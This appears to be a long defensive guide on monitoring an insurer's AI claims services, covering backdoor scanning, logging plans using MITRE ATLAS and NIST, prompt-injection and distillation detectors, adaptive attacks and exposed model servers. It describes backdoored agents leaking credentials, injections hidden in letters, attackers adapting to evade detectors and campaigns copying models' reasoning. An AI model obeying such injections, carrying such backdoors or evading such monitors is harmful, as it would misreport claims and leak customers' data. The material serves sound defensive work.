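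A clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, mainly because each scanner looks for certain kinds of backdoor and an attacker can choose another. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the Microsoft method on a model they had trained to have a backdoor. The method can recover a trigger only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples, and they found only weak evidence that theirs had.

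Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two differ. This method ranked prompts related to the hidden behaviour far higher than chance would. But the researchers had deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers. A person also has to investigate the listed prompts to decide whether the model was tampered with.

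Some backdoors leave the model's reply unchanged. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that gives its normal reply but also sends login details to an attacker when the system date is in 2026. A scanner that compares only replies would miss this backdoor, so the researchers inspected the agent's calls to its tools.

Suppose one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor, and one backdoor in five produces a fixed reply. If a scanner catches 88% of the fixed-reply backdoors and none of the others, it catches about 18% of all backdoors. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.8%.

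The scan is still worth running if it's cheap, but the insurer gains more by limiting what a backdoor could do. A trigger in a letter might make the assistant report that a loss happened while the policy was in force when it happened a week earlier, before the policy began. If a model from another maker reads the same letter, and a handler settles any disagreement, the attacker needs a backdoor that works in both models. That is harder but still possible, since both makers may have collected the same poisoned web pages.

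## Deciding which attacks to watch for and what to record

No test before release catches every vulnerability or backdoor, so the insurer also has to monitor the claims service while it runs. The insurer can notice an attack only if the attack leaves a trace in the insurer's records, and it can't go back and record events it missed. The insurer should therefore write its monitoring plan before the service opens.

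### List the assets, attackers, routes and traces

The plan starts with what the insurer could lose, who might want it and how they could reach it:

- claim payments, which a fraud ring could reach through the claim form and a dishonest handler through the staff system
- customers' letters and medical records, which a thief could reach through a flaw in the website
- the fraud model's weights, which an intruder with an administrator's password could copy
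- the claims that train the fraud model, which a ring could influence by filing claims and an investigator could alter directly
- the rented servers, which anyone with the cloud account's keys could use to mine cryptocurrency

For each route, the insurer then works out what traces the attack would leave. Suppose a fraud ring wants to learn which claims the model scores as honest. The service never shows the score, but it pays a small claim quickly if the score is below the cut-off, so the ring can tell from the speed of payment whether each claim scored below it. The ring files 20 small claims from different accounts, changing one detail each time. No single claim looks odd, but together they are noticeably similar. The insurer can see this only if it keeps the details, score, account and time of every claim and can search them together.

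The insurer cannot see some of an attacker's preparation. The assistant runs on a public model, so an attacker can download the same model and test hidden instructions on it privately. The first hostile letter the insurer receives may therefore contain instructions that already work. The plan should list such blind spots because they show which later steps of an attack need closer monitoring.

### MITRE's catalogue of attacks

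People who list attacks from memory tend to include the ones they have read about recently, and a catalogue helps them find the others. The most common catalogue for AI is MITRE ATLAS (2026), maintained by MITRE, an American nonprofit that does security research for the government. It has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into the system. A technique is a way of achieving it, a mitigation is a defence, and a case study describes a real incident or a researchers' exercise.

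Of the 16 tactics in the July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS, 14 match tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack tailored to it. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, also counts 16 tactics, with 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of a technique. In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, 112 in all, with 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. The insurer should therefore note which release its plan uses.

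The tactics help an analyst follow an attack from start to finish. An intruder who wants the fraud model might read the insurer's technical blog (reconnaissance), sign in with a stolen password (initial access), find the right server (discovery), gather the weights and settings (collection) and copy them out (exfiltration). They then prepare a low-scoring false claim offline (AI attack staging) and file it (impact). The insurer can't see the staging, so it has to notice the intruder before the copying finishes or recognise the false claim when it arrives.

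MITRE ATLAS also labels each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" that attackers have used it. An insurer with little time could start with the realized techniques. But the label doesn't reliably show how easy a technique is. For example, reading a company's technical blog is labeled "feasible", although it requires only a browser.

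ATLAS covers attacks on AI, not insurance fraud in general. For methods such as false identities, the claims department could use MITRE's separate Fight Fraud Framework.

### NIST's classification

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning. It sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal, which may be to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers or extract private information. For generative models it adds misuse, which means getting around the limits on what the model will do.

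They also sort attacks by what the attacker can control or access. For a predictive model such as the fraud model, this could be the training data, the labels on that data, the model itself, the inputs it receives in use, its source code, or just the ability to send it queries. The attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from full ("white-box") to little or none ("black-box").

This helps in judging a defence. A fraud ring has black-box knowledge of the fraud model, but close to white-box knowledge of the assistant, because the ring can download the same weights. A defence that works only while attackers don't know the model's internals might protect the fraud model for a while, but would be nearly useless for the assistant.

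The classification can also show where to look. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and a later input. The insurer therefore has two chances to notice the ring that files honest claims with receipts from one repair shop, first while those claims accumulate and again when the shop's name appears on a large claim.

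ATLAS is better for deciding where in an attack to place alerts, and NIST's classification is better for deciding which attackers a test should imitate. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary security guides, so NIST's classification covers copying a model by querying it but not stealing the weights file from a server. For that kind of theft, the insurer can use ATT&CK, whose October release has 703 detection strategies for company networks, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026).

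In November, NIST (2026) published a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on AI agents and has a separate index for them. The draft is open for comment until December 18, so the 2025 edition is still the latest final one.

### Seven attacks and their traces

The table applies both catalogues to the claims service. A hostile input is one that someone has altered to make a model give the wrong answer. Copying by queries means collecting a model's answers and training an imitation on them.

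| Attack | Asset at risk | Earliest visible trace | Record needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs | Claim payments | Several claims that differ in only one or two details | Every claim's details, score, account and time | Insurer |
| Prompt injection | The assistant's answers, and any data it can reach | A letter that contains instructions, perhaps in invisible type | The original file, the exact text the model received, and its answer | Insurer |
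| Poisoning | The fraud model's future decisions | An odd cluster in new training data, such as many claims from one shop | The source of each training claim, who labelled it, and every later change | Insurer for the fraud model, the maker for the assistant |
| Copying by queries | The fraud model's behaviour | Linked accounts that file more claims, or stranger ones, than real customers do | Claims and outcomes by account, over many months | Insurer |
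| Theft of weights | The weights file | An unfamiliar account or program reads the file | Sign-ins, file reads and outgoing traffic | Insurer and cloud company |
| Hijacked computing | The servers and the cloud budget | A sign-in from a new place, then a program or server nobody ordered | Cloud account activity, running programs, processor use and bills | Insurer and cloud company |
| Denial of service | The service's availability | Longer waits, or documents that take far more computing than usual | Number and size of requests, processing times and queue length | Insurer and cloud company |

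The traces in the first and fourth rows can look the same, because a ring testing the fraud model's cut-off and a thief trying to imitate the model both send unusual series of claims. One set of records can therefore be used to detect both attacks. The records for stolen weights and hijacked computing are easier to overlook, because cloud companies often don't log file reads in detail until a customer asks.

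### What to log, and for how long

A summary of each letter, such as its length and the assistant's answer, takes little space and exposes less private information than the full text, but it can't be used to find an instruction hidden in the letter. If researchers publish a new kind of prompt injection in March, an insurer that kept the full text can search February's letters for it.

Storing the full text also costs little. Suppose each claim produces 20 kilobytes of text, counting the letter, the models' outputs and the settings. At 10,000 claims a month, that is 200 megabytes. The photos and PDFs might come to 50 gigabytes, but the insurer already keeps those in its claims files, so the log needs only their hashes. Network logs might add 600 gigabytes. If a searchable log service charges £2 a gigabyte, the network logs cost £1,200 a month and the text costs 40p. The text would cost more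 for a chatbot with millions of users.

Sampling is a bad way to save money here. If the insurer logs one claim in ten at random, it will keep about two of the ring's 20 test claims. A detector that raises an alert after five similar claims would then have only a 4% chance of doing so.

Each record should also include the conditions under which the model ran. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, NIST's draft guide to AI security (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), recommends logging detection thresholds and other settings. The insurer would record the fraud model's version and cut-off, and the assistant's version, instructions and settings. If someone raises the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8, the model will flag fewer claims, and an analyst without this record might spend days looking for an attack.

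How long to keep records depends on how long an attack takes to discover. If a ring tests the model for three months and investigators discover the fraud six months later, an insurer that deletes its logs after 90 days will have no record of the testing. The repair-shop attack could take two years. An insurer could reasonably keep full text for a year and short records (account, score, outcome, model version and file hashes) for three. It should keep records of where training data came from for as long as any model trained on that data is in use.

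Privacy is a reason to record less. The letters contain medical details, and UK data protection law requires the insurer to keep personal data no longer than it needs to. A log is also a second copy that someone could steal. The insurer can replace names and policy numbers with codes that stay the same for each customer, so that analysts can still link claims. It should make the codes with a secret key and keep that key away from the log. If it used a plain hash, a thief could hash all 100 million possible eight-digit policy numbers in seconds and find the match.

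The insurer should keep the logs, like the inventory of approved models, on a separate system, out of an intruder's reach. The claims service should be able to add records there but not change them. If the insurer uses a language model to read the logs, the instructions in any hostile letters recorded there may work on that model.

### What a customer of a hosted model cannot see

The insurer runs the assistant itself, but its coding agents use models that run on their makers' servers. For those agents, it can record what they sent, what came back, when, and which model version the provider named. It usually can't see who read the weights, what happened inside the model, or whether the provider changed a safety filter. It also can't see other customers' requests, so an attack tried on 50 companies may look like a single odd request to each of them, while the provider could see all 50.

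Megas and colleagues give monitoring of outside providers their highest priority and suggest logging requests, responses and relevant measurements. They also state that the methods are the same as for any other provider. That seems too relaxed. Customers can check an ordinary payroll service's payslips against the contract, but they have no such document for checking whether a hosted model has become slightly worse at spotting hostile instructions.

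The contract has to cover some of this gap. The insurer should ask for notice of attacks and model changes, a stated retention period for the provider's own logs, and a named person who will search them in an emergency. It should also ask whether the provider stores the insurer's code and prompts, and who can read them. There is still little official guidance on who should do what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

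### What official guidance asks for

The Cyber AI Profile has the most detailed advice on monitoring, but it is not final. Megas and colleagues also suggest recording AI systems' network traffic separately, so that an analyst can quickly tell whether a person or an AI started an activity. They suggest that organisations monitor how staff use AI tools, in case someone shares sensitive data, and monitor power, heat and physical access around the machines that run AI defences.

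NIST published that text as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and has since renamed the project. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". Searches for the old names may miss newer documents because NIST, like the OCC, now writes "super intelligence". NIST plans a full public draft and another workshop before the final version, according to its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). At those sessions in April, NIST also discussed changing or dropping the priority levels, so the insurer shouldn't build its plan around them.

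NIST's control overlays, each of which adapts its general list of security controls to one kind of system, are further behind. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five, including one for predictive models and one for language-model assistants, which would suit the insurer's two models. So far NIST has published only a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive models. It plans to publish the full set by early 2027.

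The UK's code of practice for AI cyber security, published in January 2025, is final but voluntary. One of its 13 principles covers monitoring. Under that principle, operators "shall" log system and user actions, but only "should" analyse the logs for anomalies and watch for changes in the model's behaviour. An operator could therefore meet the "shall" requirement without reading the logs. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which is also final.

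An insurer that wants a finished document to cite should use the UK code or the ETSI standard, and take practical ideas from the NIST drafts.

### Measure the coverage

To find the gaps in its plan, the insurer can go through the ATLAS techniques and mark each relevant one as detected, recorded only or invisible. "Detected" means an alert reaches a person. "Recorded only" means the evidence exists but doesn't trigger an alert.

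| Technique | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in a customer's letter | Detected | 18 of 20 test letters raised an alert |
| Searching the insurer's own websites | Recorded only | The web server logs visits, but no alert uses them |
| Copying the weights from the server | Recorded only | The log of file reads is on, but nobody checks it |
| Building a substitute model to practise on | Invisible | It happens on the attacker's computer |

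Suppose 80 techniques apply, and the insurer marks 28 as detected, 32 as recorded only and 20 as invisible. Its coverage is 35%, and it could raise that to 75% by writing alerts for the 32, without collecting anything new. It should write an alert for copying the weights well before one for website searches, which are mostly innocent and would produce many false alarms.

A table with every row marked "detected" can still mislead, because one row may stand for many versions of an attack. For example, an alert for white text on a white page will miss the same instruction in black type. In its *Blog Posts*, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has proposed measuring how many versions of a technique a defender covers and how good each detection is. Even the first row's result, 18 of 20 detected, is consistent with a true detection rate from 70% to 97%, and that range applies only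 to letters like the ones in the test.

The rows may also depend on each other. If an attack has five steps and the insurer's alert for each step has an independent 50% chance of detecting it, the insurer has a 97% chance of detecting at least one step. But if all five alerts use the same log, and that log works only half the time, the chance can't be higher than 50%. The insurer should record which log each alert needs and set a separate alert for when a log stops receiving entries.

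The best way to keep the table from overstating what the team can detect is to mark a technique as detected only after someone has carried it out and an alert has reached the person on duty. MITRE is preparing tools for this, and Cunningham and Dotter report that the first scenarios include prompt injection against companies' chatbots. The insurer can start with a simpler test by sending its own service a letter with a hidden instruction, on a weekend, without warning the team that handles alerts.

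## Detecting attacks made through inputs and queries

A detector is a program that searches records and decides whether a claim, a letter or a series of requests looks like an attack. An attacker with no access to the insurer's servers can still adjust a false claim until the fraud model scores it as honest, or hide instructions in a letter. Some customers of companies that sell access to large models send millions of requests and train their own models on the answers. Detectors exist for all of these attacks, but most of their alerts can be false because attacks are rare.

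### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an online service receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Each day it flags 95 attacks and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The share of alerts that are real is

95 / (95 + 5,000) = 1.9%.

If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, one day's alerts take about 425 hours. A detector that caught every attack would hardly help, since it would add only five real alerts. The service has to cut the false ones, and there are several ways to do so:

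| Set-up | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Second check that makes different mistakes | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Second check that makes similar mistakes | 86 | 2,500 | 3% |
| Stricter setting | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Alert after three flags on one account | 5 accounts | 1 or 2 accounts | about 77% |

Both second checks confirm 90% of the real alerts. The one that uses different evidence, such as what the model did after reading a letter, confirms only 2% of the false alerts, while the one that rereads the same text in much the same way confirms half. The stricter setting has a false alarm rate of 0.01% but catches only 70% of attacks.

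For the last row, suppose that in one day 100,000 honest accounts send ten requests each and five attackers send 20 each. The detector will almost certainly flag each attacker at least three times. If false alarms are random, an honest account has about a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of being flagged three times. But false alarms often recur for the same customers. If 100 honest customers regularly send text that sets off the detector, only about 5% of the accounts flagged three times will belong to attackers. An attacker who uses a new account for every request never gets three flags on one account, so the service should also group accounts by payment card, address and device.

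The insurer has an easier job because it handles only 10,000 claims a month. A 0.5% false alarm rate would produce about 50 false alerts a month, or two or three each working day, and a person can read those. A service with a million requests a day needs a far lower rate. Showing that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless requests without an alarm, by the formula the validator used for unflagged claims.

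### Altered inputs

A model's answer can depend heavily on details that shouldn't matter much. The fraud ring described earlier exploits this by refiling a false claim with one detail changed each time, until the claim scores below the 0.7 cut-off. An attacker can sometimes change the answer of a model that reads photographs by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

The insurer can search for the failed attempts with a program that compares each new claim with every claim from the past year and reports groups that differ in only one or two details. Comparing 10,000 new claims with 120,000 old ones takes 1.2 billion comparisons, which requires little computing power if the records are simple. Storms are the main source of false alarms, because hundreds of honest neighbours file nearly identical roof claims afterwards. A fraud ring that changes many details at once may escape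 detection.

A statistical test can also find claims that bunch just under the cut-off. If about 50 claims a month usually score between 0.68 and 0.70, chance alone typically moves that number by about √50, or 7. A month with 85 such claims is 35 above normal, five times the typical variation, so it needs an explanation. The test costs almost nothing to run, but it works only on groups of claims. A ring that files ten claims in a month would probably go unnoticed, and a new type of policy could shift the scores without any attack.

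Another detector changes the input slightly, runs the model again, and flags the input if the answer changes. For example, compressing a photograph rarely changes the answer for an ordinary picture but often disrupts an attacker's adjustments. This method doubles the number of times the model runs. It also flags harmless inputs that are close to the cut-off between two answers, and it fails if the attacker developed the adjustments using compressed photographs.

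These detectors do little against an attacker who has stolen the model's weights and refined a claim on a private copy, because the insurer receives only the finished claim. The insurer's best chance of catching it is the random sample of unflagged files that investigators already open each month.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and a customer's letter as one stream of text. Training teaches it to obey the instructions and treat the letter as information, but it sometimes follows instructions in the letter. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing instructions in text the model will read, such as a letter, a web page or a code comment.

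The detector that needs the least computation is a text classifier, a small model trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. It checks each letter before the assistant reads it, which adds a fraction of a second. It can mistake harmless letters for attacks because both can contain the same words. For example, a customer might write, "Please ignore my previous letter, the leak started on Tuesday."

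*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) measured this on NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks. Adding one new component to a detector raised its false alarms from three (0.9%) to 13 (3.8%). The insurer's rate would probably be lower, since few of its letters contain such words. The paper also shows that a developer's own test can overstate how well a detector works. The detector had a perfect score on a set of invented attacks, but these were not strictly held-out tests. With one component switched off, it caught 22 of 30 attacks, including every attempt to steal data but only one in six attempts to make the model reveal its instructions.

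The form in which text reaches the model also matters, because invisible text on a page is still present after a program extracts the page's text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a collection of tests for web agents, therefore measures detection on three views of the same page and counts the attacks that a detector finds in only some of them. People put such attacks on public websites, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examines who places them there, whether human visitors can see them, how long they stay up, and whether they still work after software has reduced the page to plain text.

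The insurer can compare the text its assistant receives with the text visible on the page. It should raise an alert when hidden words differ from the visible ones, but not just because a document contains invisible text, since many scanned PDFs have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. This comparison doesn't detect instructions written in visible text.

Another type of detector uses the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it calculates while processing the text, instead of the words themselves. The insurer runs the model on letters with and without injected instructions, records these numbers at one stage of the calculation, and trains a simple formula, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. A probe needs very little computing. A model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word, and a probe that reads 4,000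 of the model's internal values adds 4,000 more.

The insurer can build a probe for its assistant because it has the weights. For the hosted models behind its coding agents, it would have to rely on the provider to run one. A probe needs retraining whenever the model changes, and it may have learned to detect an incidental feature of the training letters, such as their length. An attacker can also download the same public model, build a similar probe and practise evading it. Still, a probe is a promising second check because it uses different evidence from a text classifier.

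Finally, a monitor can look for attacks in the model's behaviour. An action check compares what an agent is about to do with the job it was given. If a coding agent that is supposed to fix a spelling mistake tries to upload a file of passwords, the check can stop it, however the hostile instruction was worded. The check requires an extra model call for each action, or much less computation if a program can apply fixed rules.

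Action checks can raise many false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested one, DeAction, on harmless web pages. It raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs with an agent that controls a web browser, and in 5 of 60 with an agent that controls a whole computer. The other detectors in the study raised none. But the 60 runs used only 20 different pages, and repeated runs on a page tend to give the same result. Zero alarms on 20 independent pages is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 14%.

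Even a perfect action check would miss an injection that makes the assistant do its normal job wrongly. If an injection in a letter causes the assistant to report 3 May as the date of a burst pipe instead of 28 April, the action looks like any other claim summary.

### Tests against people who adapt

A detector's score on old attacks is a poor guide to how well it will do against someone who keeps trying. An attacker who can see which attempts fail will revise them. *BrowseSafe++* includes a test that imitates this by starting from injections found on web pages and rewriting those that fail. The paper cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which showed that a defence can resist a fixed list of attacks and still fail against an adaptive attacker.

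In a small trial in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, the new component caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 once the attacks were adapted to it. The paper concludes that the detector needs other layers that work differently.

Retraining a detector on new attacks can restore its catch rate, but it can also cause many more false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tested attacks that used hostile pop-ups on web pages. With a detector called WARD-2B in place, the attacks took over the whole-computer agent in 91.5% of runs and the browser agent in 87%. After the detector was retrained on the attack pages, both figures fell to zero. However, its false alarm rate on similar pop-ups with legitimate notices rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the whole-computer agent and to 76.7% for the browser agent. The retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups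 in general, since it also flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups from another collection, where the original had flagged none.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts made a model break a rule. The average success rate was 5.7% when participants typed their attacks directly and 27.1% when they placed them in material the agent would read. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 4.2% and 36.8%.

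Those averages don't weight every attempt equally, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%. Either figure is a problem for a service that lets people try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, ten tries per rule brought the success rate close to 100% on most models.

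The models in that competition are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition, which tested agents that write code, use tools and operate computers. Its organisers kept 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 harmful behaviours, with at most nine for each pairing of model and behaviour. For some pairings, nobody succeeded. The organisers have not published most of the attack texts, but they offer to test models against the full set on request. An insurer could use this offer to check its own assistant.

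### Detect hostile text or limit the damage

Security engineers disagree about how much effort to put into recognising hostile text. Some would rather assume that an attacker will eventually deceive the model, and restrict what a deceived model can do. For example, an agent that reads strangers' letters would have no access to other customers' records and no way to send data out.

The results above are the main argument for limits. An attacker can reword an injection endlessly, but that won't give the assistant a password it doesn't have. Limits also don't raise alerts, so they avoid the base-rate problem.

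Supporters of detection answer that limits make agents much less useful. A coding agent has to read outside documentation, see private code and run commands, and an attacker wants that same combination. Asking a person to approve every risky action doesn't solve this, because people who approve 50 harmless actions a day stop reading them. Limits also don't prevent harm done within the agent's permitted job, as with the false date of the burst pipe. An insurer that never looks for hostile text also won't learn that someone is attacking it.

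To compare the two approaches, suppose a successful injection costs the insurer £100,000 on average if the assistant can reach every claim and the payment system, but £2,000 if it can only misreport the claim it is processing.

| Defence | Average loss if the detector catches 95% | Average loss if the attacker adapts and it catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Detector only | £5,000 | £90,000 |
| Limits only | £2,000 | £2,000 |
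| Both | £100 | £1,800 |

The insurer should limit what the claims assistant can do before adding a detector. The assistant needs to return only a date, a cause and an amount, so a program can reject any other output, and the assistant needs no access to payments or other claims. A detector is still worth adding because it reduces the remaining loss from copied attacks and identifies letters that deserve a closer look. The coding agents are harder to limit. Even if the insurer keeps them away from live customer data and lets them contact only approved websites, they will still have enough freedom to do damage, so it has more reason to pay for checks on their actions and accept some false alarms.

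### Copying a model through queries

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes an attack when someone collects the answers without permission. The model's written reasoning is often the most valuable material, because it shows how the model reached its answers.

The insurer's fraud model is a poor target, because each claim reveals so little about its score that a thief would need to submit a great many claims to build a good imitation. Companies that sell access to general-purpose models are much more exposed, since their models return long, detailed answers to anyone who pays.

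A single distillation request usually looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Other signs include accounts that share payment methods, send synchronized requests, or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open.

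Counting requests per account catches some campaigns but misses those in which each account sends only a few. At the peak of the largest campaign that Anthropic has described, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that 4,000 users in a campaign against OpenAI sent 16,000 prompts over two days in July, an average of four each. No sensible limit per account would have stopped those users, but OpenAI found them because their prompts followed a similar pattern.

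False alarms are less of a problem here than with prompt injection, because a campaign can make up a noticeable share of all traffic. If a campaign sends 10,000 of a million requests (1%), the detector from the base-rate example flags 9,500 of them and about 5,000 harmless requests, so about two-thirds of its alerts are real.

But some copying leaves the provider little to detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses the Chinese company SenseTime of buying transcripts from resellers, who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. The requests in those transcripts came from users with real questions. Resellers also mix copying with ordinary traffic. One network Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

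### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these messages to MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

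In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven companies and gave volumes for five:

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
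| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times February's total. But the periods differ and Anthropic had improved its detectors, so the true growth could be smaller. DeepSeek's daily volume was more than three times Moonshot's.

Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests and showed customers Claude's answers as if its own model had written them. Some of the requests contained internal code and working passwords. An insurer whose agents used such a service could have sent its code to another company without knowing.

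OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that attackers manipulated the company's model into reproducing its encrypted reasoning, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. According to CyberScoop, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down. OpenAI has since fixed the fault that made the attack possible.

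Both companies now try to make copying less rewarding as well as detect it. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) reports that Anthropic found a model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The summaries reduce the benefit of copying without removing it. Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier with a false alarm rate below 0.1%, and sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Anthropic has lost a meaningful amount of revenue by turning copiers away.

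In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), go further and advise AI companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers. This would spoil the copied data without alerting the attacker. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing it, which for an insurer could mean faulty code. Blocking the request is fairer, because an honest customer can then complain.

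### What outsiders can confirm

Reports from several organisations give good evidence that people are copying AI models on a large scale. Just Security recounts that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. Google has described frequent attempts to copy its Gemini model, although The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* notes that Google did not name any group responsible.

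Outsiders can't check the volumes or who was responsible, because the request logs are private. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies by matching internet addresses, payment details and request data, sometimes with help from other firms that saw the same activity. The method is reasonable, but outsiders can't repeat it. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July activity but published no technical evidence, as CyberScoop points out. The accusers also have a stake in these claims, because they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic cites the campaigns in arguing for restrictions on chip exports to China.

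The government advisory carries official weight, but it may not be independent evidence, because Anthropic shares technical details with the authorities. Its dates also can't all be right. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 early that year, so it couldn't have used them for R1, though it could have used them for later versions of V3.

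The success of the new defences is just as hard to check. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the defences have cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so the reduction would look larger than it is if copiers have found a method that is harder to detect. Outsiders can compare the wording of a suspected copy with Claude's, but a resemblance wouldn't show whether the copy's maker ran a campaign, bought transcripts or collected Claude's answers from public websites. An auditor would need Anthropic's logs and the maker's training data to find out.

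## Detecting attacks on the servers and software that run models

An intruder who gets into the servers that run a model can copy its weights, mine cryptocurrency on the processors or take the passwords the model uses to reach other systems. None of this requires fooling the model with altered claims or hidden instructions.

### The layers under a model

The insurer's models run on processors in rented servers. A program called a cluster scheduler decides which job runs on which server. Serving software loads a model's weights, accepts requests and returns answers. To use a model on a provider's servers, a program sends an interface key, a long password that the provider also uses to identify whom to bill. A model may also be connected to tools, such as a database it can search or a program that runs commands.

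| Layer | Typical attack | Signal | Routine check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Hijacked computing, often to mine cryptocurrency | Busy processors when no claims are arriving | Compare processor use with the number of claims every hour |
| Cluster scheduler | An intruder starts a job nobody ordered | A job from an unfamiliar account | Compare running jobs with an approved list every day |
| Serving software | Strangers reach an open server, or a package it uses turns hostile | Requests from unknown addresses, or a changed package | Scan from outside, and fix every package's version |
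| Interface keys | Theft | Spending at odd hours or from a new place | Set a spending alert and a limit for each key |
| Connected tools | An intruder uses them to reach other systems | A tool contacts a computer it has never contacted before | Log each call with the person or program behind it |
| Weights file | Copying | An unfamiliar program reads the file, or outgoing traffic jumps | Limit outgoing data |

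### Model servers open to the internet

One wrong setting can open a model server to everyone. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, accepts requests only from its own computer until someone changes that setting, and it doesn't ask for a password by default. *Silent Brothers*, by the security company SentinelLABS, describes a 293-day search for open Ollama servers, run with Censys, a firm that scans the internet. The search found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for 76% of all sightings. About 48% of the servers advertised that their models could use tools, so a stranger might be able to make them do more than generate text.

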